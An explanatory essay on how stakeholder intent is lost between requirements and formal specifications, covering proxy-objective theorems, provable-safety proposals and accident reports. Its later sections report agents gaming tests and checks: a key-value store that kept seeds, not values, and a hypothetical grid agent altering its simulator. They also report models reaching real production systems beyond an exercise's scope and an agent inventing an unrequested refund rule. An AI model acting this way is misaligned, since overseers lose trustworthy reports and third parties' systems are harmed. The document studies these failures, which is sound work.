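# How Stakeholder Intent Is Lost on the Way to a Formal Specification, and How That Causes Misalignment

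## From what people want to what a formal specification says

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system should do and writing it down. Its main product is a set of requirements, which are statements of what should be true in the world once the system is in use. In most projects, people write them in ordinary language. Where a failure could kill people or cost a lot of money, engineers sometimes also write a formal specification, which states the system's required behaviour in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check a program against it.

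A program can pass such a check and still do something nobody wanted, because the check compares the program with the specification, which may differ from what people had in mind. Misalignment here means that a system satisfies or pursues an objective that differs from what its stakeholders want. The problem is much older than today's artificial intelligence, but it matters more now because language models write programs and tests very quickly, and can write the formal specifications too.

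### The chain and the people in it

The chain starts with stakeholder intent, which is what the people entitled to judge a system want it to do. These people may be users or those who stand in for them, such as product managers, domain experts and safety reviewers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that intent has no authoritative recorded form. When somebody writes down part of the intent, that text is a requirement. Requirements engineers call this work elicitation and do it through interviews, workshops, observation and prototypes.

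The step from requirement to specification is less obvious. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates it with a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter. Both are about visitors entering, which the controlling computer cannot sense. It can sense a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the barrier. A specification may mention only events like these, which the computer shares with its surroundings. It may constrain only the events that the computer controls, and it may make an action depend only on what has already happened. So "entries never exceed payments" has to become a rule about when to lock the barrier, given the coins and pushes so far. The customer prefers this requirement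 to strict alternation of payments and entries, which would be a nuisance for teachers with groups of children.

Requirements engineers often write the specification as well, sometimes with a specialist in formal methods, and programmers then implement it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes the specification as a bridge between people who know the application and people who know how to build software. It lets programmers reason about their program without considering the customer's requirement or the world outside the computer. But a programmer who sees only the specification is poorly placed to notice when it doesn't match what the customer needs. Coding agents can further reduce the number of people involved. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes agents that interpret a specification, write the program and its tests, repair the failures and declare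 the result ready for release.

### The condition that ties the chain together

Zave and Jackson set out their full framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). According to Zave, it makes it possible to say exactly when requirements engineering is complete. The test is a single line:

D, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements, the things that stakeholders wish to be true in the world. S is the specification of how the machine behaves where it meets the world. D is the set of domain assumptions: statements about the world that the system relies on but does not bring about. The comma means "together with", and the symbol ⊢ means "entails". R must follow by logic from D and S with no further knowledge of the world, so anything else that the argument needs has to go into D, where people can examine it. (The letters vary. Jackson writes E for D, and Sion and April write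 W.)

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), uses a railway crossing as an exercise. The requirement R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification S tells the machine to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. S does not guarantee R by itself, but it does under two domain assumptions: the gate comes down within 10 seconds, and trains travel at less than 20 metres per second. A train then needs more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, so the gate is down before it arrives. If the railway later ran an express at 25 metres per second, the train would reach the crossing in 8 seconds, when the gate may still be coming down, even though the software still satisfies S.

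The slides also include a real case, credited to Jackson. An aircraft's designers wanted reverse thrust to be available if and only if the plane was moving on the runway. The control system could not sense that directly, but it could sense pulses from the wheels. The designers assumed that the plane moves on the runway exactly when its wheels turn, and that pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn. Given these assumptions, the rule "allow reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive" entails the requirement. But the first assumption was false. On a wet runway the wheels hydroplaned instead of turning, so the system blocked reverse thrust and the plane overshot the runway.

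If the entailment fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three remedies: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain assumptions, or weaken the requirements. Strengthening the domain assumptions is tempting because it takes only a sentence and requires no change to the world.

Machine learning makes D harder to inspect. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car that brakes when a trained model detects a pedestrian. The car's behaviour depends on assumptions implicit in the training data, which nobody had to write down. Systematically varying the scenarios revealed failures with small children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

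### Verification, validation and the quality of a specification

Sion and April add a second condition for the last link of the chain, which is that the program P must satisfy the specification S. Verification checks this condition, while validation checks that the specification, or the finished system, is what stakeholders wanted.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification. Tests cover some of a program's possible executions, while a sound proof covers every execution that the assumed environment allows. Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps that such a proof does not close. The requirement gap is the difference between stakeholder intent and the recorded requirements, and the model gap is the difference between the world assumed during checking and the world in which the system runs. They argue that, in general, neither gap can be certified as closed.

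Validation has no comparable procedure, but there are ways to say how good a specification is. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses two properties. A sound specification rejects no correct behaviour. A complete specification rejects incorrect behaviour, and one that lets some of it through is weak. (Logicians also apply both words to proof systems, with a different meaning.)

Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists, a and b. It had two clauses. The result contains no repeats, and for every x:

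x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". It is sound, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the formula restricts what may appear in the result without requiring anything to appear. Replacing "⇒" (if … then) with "⇔" (if and only if) fixes this.

An automated check had found the fault. The method first confirms that the specification accepts test cases with known correct outputs, which is evidence of soundness. It then alters the outputs and counts how many the specification rejects, which measures completeness. The scores are calculated automatically, but they depend on the test cases, and supplying the correct outputs is still validation because it takes somebody who knows what the user wants.

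### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Many requirements concern behaviour over time. Temporal logic expresses them with a few operators, and these three do most of the work:

- □(open → stationary): *always*, if the lift doors are open, the lift is stationary.
- ◇arrived: *eventually*, now or at some later moment, the lift arrives.
- locked U paid: the barrier stays locked *until* somebody pays.

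Engineers combine the operators. The formula □(called → ◇arrived) means that every call for the lift eventually gets a response.

The operators have exact meanings that differ from those of the English words. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a lift that arrives next year satisfies ◇arrived, even if the customer asked for it to come "reasonably soon". Jackson's pattern for specifications avoids this by requiring the machine to cause an event within time t whenever a condition holds.

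"Until" can also be mistranslated, because the same English sentence can correspond to two different operators. The standard "until" operator requires the second event to happen at some point, so "locked U paid" is true only if somebody eventually pays. The turnstile's computer cannot make anyone insert a coin, and if no visitor ever came, the formula would be false even if the machine worked perfectly. An engineer who only wants the barrier to stay locked for as long as nobody has paid needs a weaker operator, usually called "weak until", which allows the wait to go on for ever.

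### How intent gets lost

Krentsel and colleagues name four sources of the requirement gap: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. False domain assumptions produce the model gap. Translation errors are mistakes in turning a requirement into a formula. The examples below are from Krentsel and colleagues, except the last, Lahiri's list function.

| Kind of loss | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
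| Omission | No requirement states something that stakeholders need | "Put and get values" leaves out keeping the values after a crash |
| Ambiguity | A requirement has two or more reasonable readings | "Prioritize VIP traffic" means one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team |
| Conflict | Two requirements compete and nobody has said which comes first | A strict limit on delay, and a rule to encrypt every request |
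| Change | The requirement was right once, and intent has moved on | A regulation or an accepted trade-off changes after release |
| False domain assumption | D contains something untrue | A proof about surviving crashes relies on a guarantee that the storage device does not provide |
| Error in translation | The formula does not mean what the requirement means | "⇒" where the author needed "⇔" |

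Ambiguity and translation errors are especially easy to confuse, because a translator can accurately formalize one reading of an ambiguous sentence and still produce the wrong specification if the stakeholder meant another.

### One sentence, four specifications

Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss an example of this from Parnas, Asmis and Madey. A controller must shut off the pumps that serve a water tank if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This requirement is ambiguous despite its numbers and units, because it does not define what it means for a continually varying level to remain above 100 metres. Kamsties and colleagues list four readings, which compare the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over the past four seconds with 100 metres.

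All four fit the same temporal formula, □(m > 100 → off), where "off" means that the pumps are off. They differ in how they compute m from the level h over the last four seconds. Our made-up example uses levels of 105, 103, 99 and 106 metres, each standing for one second.

| Reading | m, from levels h₁ to h₄ | Value in metres | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) / 4 | 103.25 | Shut off |
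| Median | Midpoint of the two middle levels, here 103 and 105 | 104 | Shut off |
| Root mean square | √((h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + h₄²) / 4) | 103.28 | Shut off |
| Minimum | min(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | 99 | Keep running |

Kamsties and colleagues report that the software engineers did not notice the ambiguity and assumed that the water level meant its minimum. That interpretation is dangerous when the tank has large, fast waves. If the water stood at 110 metres and a wave trough briefly lowered it to 99 every three seconds, the pumps would never stop. Engineers in many other fields would normally use the root mean square, so the interpretation depended on the engineer's training.

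The minimum of a set of levels never exceeds their mean, median or root mean square, so whenever the minimum formula requires a shut-off, the other three formulas do too. They can also require one when the minimum formula does not. If the customer meant any of those three, the engineers' specification therefore rejected no correct controller but accepted some dangerous ones. None of the four formulas specifies when the pumps should run, so a controller that never starts them satisfies all four.

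Unnoticed disambiguation means choosing one reading of a requirement without seeing that there are others. Experimenters have since studied it in people who write formal specifications. Formal notation does not prevent it. Kamsties and colleagues warn that an ambiguous requirement often becomes "unambiguously wrong" when it is translated, and that the client's experts often cannot read the formal language well enough to object. Being sensitive to language doesn't help much either. Anyone can see that "show the weather for the next 24 hours" might mean a day-long display or a forecast, but only someone who knows about the tank can see the ambiguity in the water level requirement. Kamsties and colleagues report that 4 ambiguities in one requirements document were purely linguistic, while 54 depended on knowledge of the context. The proportion may be quite different in other documents.

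### Autoformalization and intent formalization

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, now usually by a language model. Lahiri uses the term only for translating a complete text, where the aim is full fidelity to the source, and contrasts it with "intent formalization", which starts from an incomplete request.

Lahiri's example of such a request is to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might expect [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, while another might expect [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. Careful translation cannot settle which is meant, because the wording fits both. Intent formalization can also produce a partial specification. This may be a few tests for the cases where different models would write different code, or assertions that the computer checks while the program runs.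 With more effort, the result may be a logical contract that a verifier proves the code satisfies for all inputs, or a description in a specialised language from which a tool generates correct code.

The two tasks need different tests of correctness. Someone who has never met the author can check a formula against a complete text, but when the request is incomplete, Lahiri writes, the user is the only authority on whether the specification is correct. It can be hard to tell which task one is facing. The water-tank sentence reads like a finished requirement, so a human or machine translator could produce the minimum formula, which would score well for fidelity to the text but leave the pumps running.

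## Why a proof cannot show that the specification is right, and how optimisation exploits the difference

Suppose an engineer proves that a pump controller satisfies the minimum formula for the water tank. Even if the proof is correct, when the tank has large waves, the pumps will still run when they should stop. The proof shows only that the program satisfies the formula, and this formula does not express what the customer wanted.

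Such a mistake may do little damage when a person writes the program, because people tend to do something sensible where the specification leaves them a choice. It becomes more dangerous when an optimiser searches for the program that scores best.

### The three gaps

Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop. A developer or coding agent keeps revising a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

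E(P, R, M) = pass

R stands for the recorded requirements, including any formal specification. M is the environment model, meaning the conditions under which the evaluator checks the program. It roughly corresponds to the domain assumptions D in Zave and Jackson's entailment condition. The evaluator may be a code review, a test suite or a machine-checked proof. Only P changes during one run of the loop. Stakeholder intent (I) and the real world (W) do not appear in the formula.

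| Gap | What differs | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | R and I | In general nothing, though stakeholders' judgement can narrow it |
| Model gap | M and W | In general nothing, though evidence from real use can narrow it |
| Evaluation gap | E accepts P, but P violates R in some execution that M allows | A sound proof, for a fixed R and M |

The evaluation gap usually arises because tests miss a case. It lies inside the loop, where P, R and M can all be inspected, so a proof can close it if the proof system is sound and the proof-checking software is correct. However, researchers have found flaws in formally proved systems.

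A proof cannot close the requirement gap because it can only relate exact statements to each other. To prove that R matches I, somebody would first have to write I down exactly. The result would be a second set of requirements, perhaps a better one, and nobody would yet know whether it matched what people wanted. Similarly, adding detail to M to close the model gap produces a larger M, which may also leave out something important.

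### Why nobody can certify that the requirements are right

Stakeholders could in principle do the job without logic. They would look at every possible execution of the program and say which ones they accept, and R would be the list of their verdicts. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this is generally infeasible:

- **Intent is partly tacit.** People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. A requirement that seems obvious may stay unwritten until a program violates it.
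- **Stakeholders learn what they want as they go.** A company may realise that a human should approve large refunds only after an agent has processed its first four-figure one.
- **There are too many executions.** Describing them all would take a complete account of every condition in the world that could affect the result. Anyone who had such an account would already have closed the model gap.

A program that predicts the stakeholders' verdicts could replace the list, but one trained on past verdicts might match them all and still mispredict the next one. A formally specified predictor would have to capture how people apply unstated knowledge, handle unfamiliar cases and revise their views. Krentsel and colleagues call such a predictor a "human simulator" for the task, and nobody knows how to build one.

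This argument is informal, and it concludes only that nobody can certify a specification of an open and changing system as right, even though the specification may be right. Krentsel and colleagues give the counterexample of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If all anyone wants is for the output to equal (x + y) mod 256, then R can state this exactly and M can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. This closes both gaps for that property, though not for the circuit's timing, power consumption or tolerance of heat. In pure mathematics, the model gap almost disappears because the relevant world is the formal system itself, but a mathematician can still translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement.

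Most software is much less bounded than an adder. Only evidence from real projects, not this argument, can show how large the requirement gap usually is.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Smith (1985), a philosopher, asked in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, what a proof of correctness would have meant for the American missile warning system of 1960. Ladkin recalls in *Limiting Program Verification* that this system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. If neither the specification nor the model of the sky accounted for the moon, engineers could have proved the program correct and it would still have raised the alarm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson likewise writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted in a blog post by egdaylight).

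Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the idea to AI. Like people who draft contracts, AI designers have to turn their goals into something they can implement, and a good deal gets lost. On this view, a system is misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. The comparison is limited because a judge can often supply a contract's missing term by asking what the parties must have meant, whereas a proof checker cannot.

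In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini introduced terms for three kinds of specification in AI safety. The ideal specification is what the designer intended, the design specification is what the designer implemented, and the revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as the difference between the ideal and design specifications. This difference is mainly what Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap. A proof can only help to show that the revealed specification agrees with the design specification.

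Even that agreement is hard to establish for a trained system. Kenton and colleagues describe the worry that a model may learn its own objective, which matches the designer's during training but departs from it in new situations.

### How an omission turns into misalignment

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, all of which a person values. The model has four main assumptions:

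- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. It moves the world through feasible states and raises the proxy as far as it will go.

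The first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the machine has no hostility towards the missing attribute, as long as the attributes compete for the same resources.

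Ending at the lower bound may be harmless if that bound is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the result becomes arbitrarily bad. For every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall low enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes utility down to any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the machine uses. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. Diminishing returns on every attribute and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy it.

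A toy case of our own shows the mechanism in numbers. A storage system has throughput t and durability d. Neither can fall below zero, and they share a budget, so that t + d ≤ 10. The true value to the customer is

V = √t + √d

but the written objective mentions only throughput. The system starts at t = 2, and the optimiser pushes t upwards.

| Throughput t (the objective) | Durability d | True value V |
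|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The optimiser helps at first because throughput is scarce. Value peaks at t = 5, where a little more throughput adds exactly as much value as the resulting loss of durability removes. By t = 8 the whole gain has gone, and the last unit of throughput alone lowers value by 0.84. The objective rises steadily throughout, so anyone who watches only throughput sees only progress. Even measuring the true value in a short trial might not reveal the problem, because the objective would look good if the trial ended at t = 5.

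Durability ends at zero, as the first theorem predicts. The "arbitrarily bad" result does not apply, because durability cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. How much harm it does to leave something out of the specification depends on how bad that thing can get.

A formal specification usually sets limits rather than a score, but much the same thing happens when a system optimises within those limits. Suppose the engineers add the requirement d ≥ 3. The optimiser now stops at t = 7, where the value is 4.38, far better than 3.16. But durability sits exactly at the stated minimum, because the optimiser can give up anything above it. The engineers may have meant 3 as the worst they could tolerate on a bad day, but it has become the system's normal durability.

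Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the objective leaves out. In the toy case this is safe but useless, because durability stays at 8 and no budget is left to raise throughput above 2. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, always aiming at whatever currently brings the most benefit per unit of budget. In the toy case they would ask for throughput at t = 2 and halt the machine at t = 5. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react.

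### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Perhaps designers could simply write a more complete objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information it would need. They assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance, that it scores outcomes and not actions, and that a very capable agent knows its environment and maximises the score. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is at most what the agent could achieve by acting in complete ignorance. For the result to stay above that threshold, the objective must carry at least

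K / p

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. K grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out from the rest. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is so unlikely to be attainable.

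A hypothetical agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid illustrates the danger. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could rule it out, but there are too many such possibilities to list.

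The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumptions. K compares the safety threshold with the performance expected from maximising an arbitrary objective. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, K is only about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is a practical size. The alarming figures require safe outcomes to be astronomically rare among the things an agent might aim at. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still assume that one group reveals nothing about another, and human preferences are surely more regular than that. Their result is a reason not to rely on patching a fixed objective one loophole at a time, but it does not estimate how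 often real systems will fail.

They also prove a counterpart to the gain at t = 5 in the toy case. Under mild conditions, even an objective that carries very little information can improve on ignorance if something limits how hard the agent optimises it.

### A key-value store that did not store values

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe Jitskit, a system they built in which language-model agents write a complete key-value store (a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request). Three "cards" describe the required properties, the hardware and the expected workload. The agents revise the program over many rounds, trying to raise its throughput while ensuring that it still passes correctness tests.

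In one early run, throughput jumped roughly sixfold after about 12 rounds without progress. This surprised a human reviewer, who read the code. The benchmark computed every test value from its key and a small seed. The program had stopped storing values and instead kept a 16-byte seed for each key, recomputing the value on every read. The tests passed because it returned the right bytes. In the team's main workloads, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, while 250 million seeds take up 4 gigabytes.

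Krentsel and colleagues blame both external gaps. They say the requirements never stated that the store must preserve arbitrary values from its clients, and admit that they had not thought to write this down. They also say the benchmark's predictable values did not represent real ones.

The first half of this diagnosis is debatable. The example requirement card in Liu and colleagues' paper already states that a read returns the last value written. A program that can only reproduce the benchmark's values violates this requirement as soon as a client writes any other value. On this reading, the requirement was adequate but the test data were not, and trying to prove the program correct for arbitrary values would have exposed the trick. The case is therefore stronger evidence against testing with predictable data than against formal proof.

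Two other cases are clearer examples of omission. Liu and colleagues gave the agent a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and its first workable program used 8.0 gigabytes while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. Whoever wrote the card had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some room. After the team added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent free. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an optimiser that had to balance the load in a "mixture of experts" model, which divides its work among many sub-networks. The optimiser improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The objective did not require every sub-network to be used, so a proof that the program met the objective would have been valid.

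Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the code alone whether a shortcut is a cheat. In another run the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers, and the program used them directly as positions in a table, which would return wrong results for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues regard this as a hack, but add that if the customer's keys really are packed whole numbers, the same code is a legitimate optimisation and that fact about the keys belongs on the workload card.

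### Would a capable system not know what people meant?

Any strong language model can explain that a database should keep its data, so it may seem odd to expect such a model to exploit a specification that omits this requirement. Some researchers doubt that a brilliant system would take its instructions literally. Marklund and colleagues cite, among others, a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out to debunk the "dumb superintelligence" myth.

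In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) reject the premise that language models infer an organisation's implicit objectives. They warn of "specification overfitting", where a program closely fits the written text but does not meet the need behind it. But they offer no test of what models can infer, and some of their own evidence counts against their claim. They cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which even GPT-4, now an old model, made good use of context. Its accuracy rose from about 41 to 81 per cent when it was given whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences.

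Models often know what people mean, but the loop can discard that knowledge. In the toy storage system, an agent might guess that durability matters and stop at t = 5, while another design goes to t = 10. A checker that enforces only the written text accepts both designs, and the objective ranks the second higher, so selection discards the first. If the specification encodes the wrong reading of a request, such as "remove duplicates", the checker may even reject the program that the user wanted.

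*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates. This is true of a checker, but it seems wrong for language models, which can discuss the difference at length.

Jitskit provides some evidence that a model can recognise violations of intent and still commit them. One of its agents, an auditor, reads the code, flags behaviour that passes the tests but violates the intent of the specification, and writes new tests to block it. In the main experiments, the same model, Opus 4.7, powered both Jitskit and a plain coding agent that had no auditor. The plain agent, whose task was speed, cheated on several tasks. In one it cut values down to a fixed length, and in another it postponed part of the work to an untimed phase. The comparison does not isolate the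 auditor's effect, because the plain agent also lacked Jitskit's planner and critic.

Inference can also go wrong. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Claude models. In three runs, models doing security exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into the production systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. An agent can also invent a rule when it fills in what a text leaves out. For example, an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests may be following a business rule that nobody wanted.

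Some questions about intent have no answer for a model to infer. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of whether files deleted after a backup was made should stay deleted when someone restores it. They argue that a stakeholder has to make this choice and that more examples of ordinary deletion would not settle it. The objection that models can infer intent is therefore partly right. Models can narrow the requirement gap, provided that their guesses are checked, for example with a new test or a question to the customer.

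### What provably safe AI needs from a specification

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of harm is below some bound. In the notation of Krentsel and colleagues, these are M, R and a very strong E.

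The proposal requires the specification to describe effects on the world, such as injuries to people, and a formula can mention those effects only if the world model represents them. The specification must also be complete in Lahiri's sense, at least for the harms that matter, because a capable optimiser can still cause any harm that the specification does not exclude, even though the system has been certified safe. It must also be sound enough to let the system do something useful.

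Critics doubt that anyone can meet these demands outside narrow domains. Krentsel and colleagues point out that developers often formalise only part of the requirements to keep the proof manageable, and that the world changes afterwards. They warn that a sound proof about a misstated requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". Leveson adds that complex physical systems have no complete discrete mathematical models.

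In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) defends verification against an older attack by the philosopher James Fetzer. He argues that proving a theorem about the real world means proving it about a mathematical model, which people can then use to make predictions and check them. Physics has worked this way since Newton, and it has never escaped the problem of induction either. This is a good defence of the world model, which experiments can test, but it helps the safety specification less, because that can only be tested against what people find acceptable.

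Supporters can also reply that a safety specification could limit what the system can affect instead of listing everything people value. Marklund and colleagues' results give this some support, since in their model an agent that acts in ignorance does no great harm, and one that stays close to such behaviour can still be useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell caution that it is hard to make a machine leave alone a large and unknown set of attributes. A more modest option is to require a new program to behave the same way as an existing one. Krentsel and colleagues note that the old program then supplies many decisions that nobody wrote down, though it may supply old mistakes too.

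Few people on either side claim that proof is sufficient. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities to which Dalrymple contributed, defines assurance as requiring validation as well as verification. The case for provable safety is strongest for tasks like the 8-bit adder, where people can state everything they want from the system and only a small part of the world is relevant. For a system that acts in the open world, Krentsel and colleagues recommend running monitors alongside the program to check the proof's important assumptions. When an assumption fails, the operators learn that the proof no longer applies, possibly before anything has visibly gone wrong.

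## What accident investigations show about missing and wrong requirements

Investigators of a fatal crash or a lost spacecraft can often read documents that companies rarely publish, such as requirements, test records and safety assessments. Sometimes they can identify the exact sentence that was left out. Their reports therefore contain some of the most detailed evidence of how stakeholder intent gets lost, although they cover only systems that failed.

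### Two collections of incidents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each one a primary cause. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) presents the analysis, which dates from the first edition in 1995. A trade-press article, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, lists the share of incidents with each cause. The last column below converts these shares back into whole numbers of incidents.

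| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification accounts for 44 per cent of the incidents in HSE's sample, about twice the share of any other cause. But this category could include omissions, ambiguities and false domain assumptions, and the figures don't separate them. The sample is also so small that moving three incidents to other categories would cut the share to 35 per cent. HSE chose its cases to raise awareness of defects it thought were easily preventable, so 44 per cent is not an estimate for control systems in general.

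*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2023) analyses a larger set of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams gathered them over two years from mission archives, aviation reports, books and other sources. An incident qualified if the software behaved unexpectedly and, in hindsight, could perhaps have been written differently. Prokop remarks that in all 55 cases the software arguably performed exactly as programmed.

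The teams asked the same questions about every incident. They found that the software gave wrong output in 85 per cent of cases and no output in the rest. A simple timer can detect when a computer stops producing output, but wrong output is harder to recognise. In 22 cases, or 40 per cent, the teams judged that extra code could have prevented the problem. In nine, or 16 per cent, they judged that the project could not reasonably have foreseen it. They attributed only 18 per cent to poor programming or other traditional computer-science errors, and none to a compiler, programming language or operating system.

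The 40 per cent refers to missing code. Prokop grants that one could equate missing code with missing requirements, but she cautions that requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed in 2007 when it crossed the International Date Line on its first overseas deployment. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. Presumably everyone involved wanted the navigation to work on both sides of the line, but asking the stakeholders more questions would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about it.

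### Mars Polar Lander: a sentence that did not reach the programmers

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to enter the atmosphere. NASA never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme for NASA, appointed a review board. The board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early.

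Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and this movement tended to produce a brief false signal. JPL reconstructs what the software would then have done:

1. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, starting well before the legs unfolded.
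2. If two consecutive readings showed contact, it set a stored variable for that leg to "true". A false signal from the unfolding leg could do this.
3. About a minute later, 40 metres above the surface, it checked the sensors for faults. The false signal had ended, so the sensor passed.
4. It now had permission to act on a touchdown. The sensor was healthy and the stored variable was still "true", so it stopped the engines.

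The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. One line of code that set the variable back to "false" before each check would have prevented this. Engineers later added that line to the software for a lander planned for 2001.

The system requirements did contain a safeguard, which prohibited use of the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The project later changed this height to 40 metres. When engineers derived the software requirements from this passage, they left out only the sentence containing the safeguard. Unit tests check the stated software requirements, so nobody tested for the missing one.

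The faulty program arguably satisfied every touchdown requirement that reached the programmers. The last one required the software to signal a landing based on two consecutive readings from any good sensor. It did not specify when the readings had to occur, and the program used two readings from a minute earlier. A proof of correctness could therefore have succeeded. However, someone translating the requirement into temporal logic would have had to choose between "two readings now" and "two readings at some point so far", and might have noticed the problem.

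The lost sentence might not have been enough either. It was partly meant to guard against false signals from the unfolding legs, but it did not mention them. It also did not define "use". Above 40 metres, the program stored readings but did not act on them until later, so a programmer could have read the sentence, written the same code and believed that it complied. JPL's board found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements adequately specified protection against false signals.

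Another reasonable requirement made the fault possible. The software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that the load on the processor stayed constant. Engineers had learned from other missions that sudden changes in load cause trouble. If the software had started reading the sensors only at 40 metres, it would have missed the false signals.

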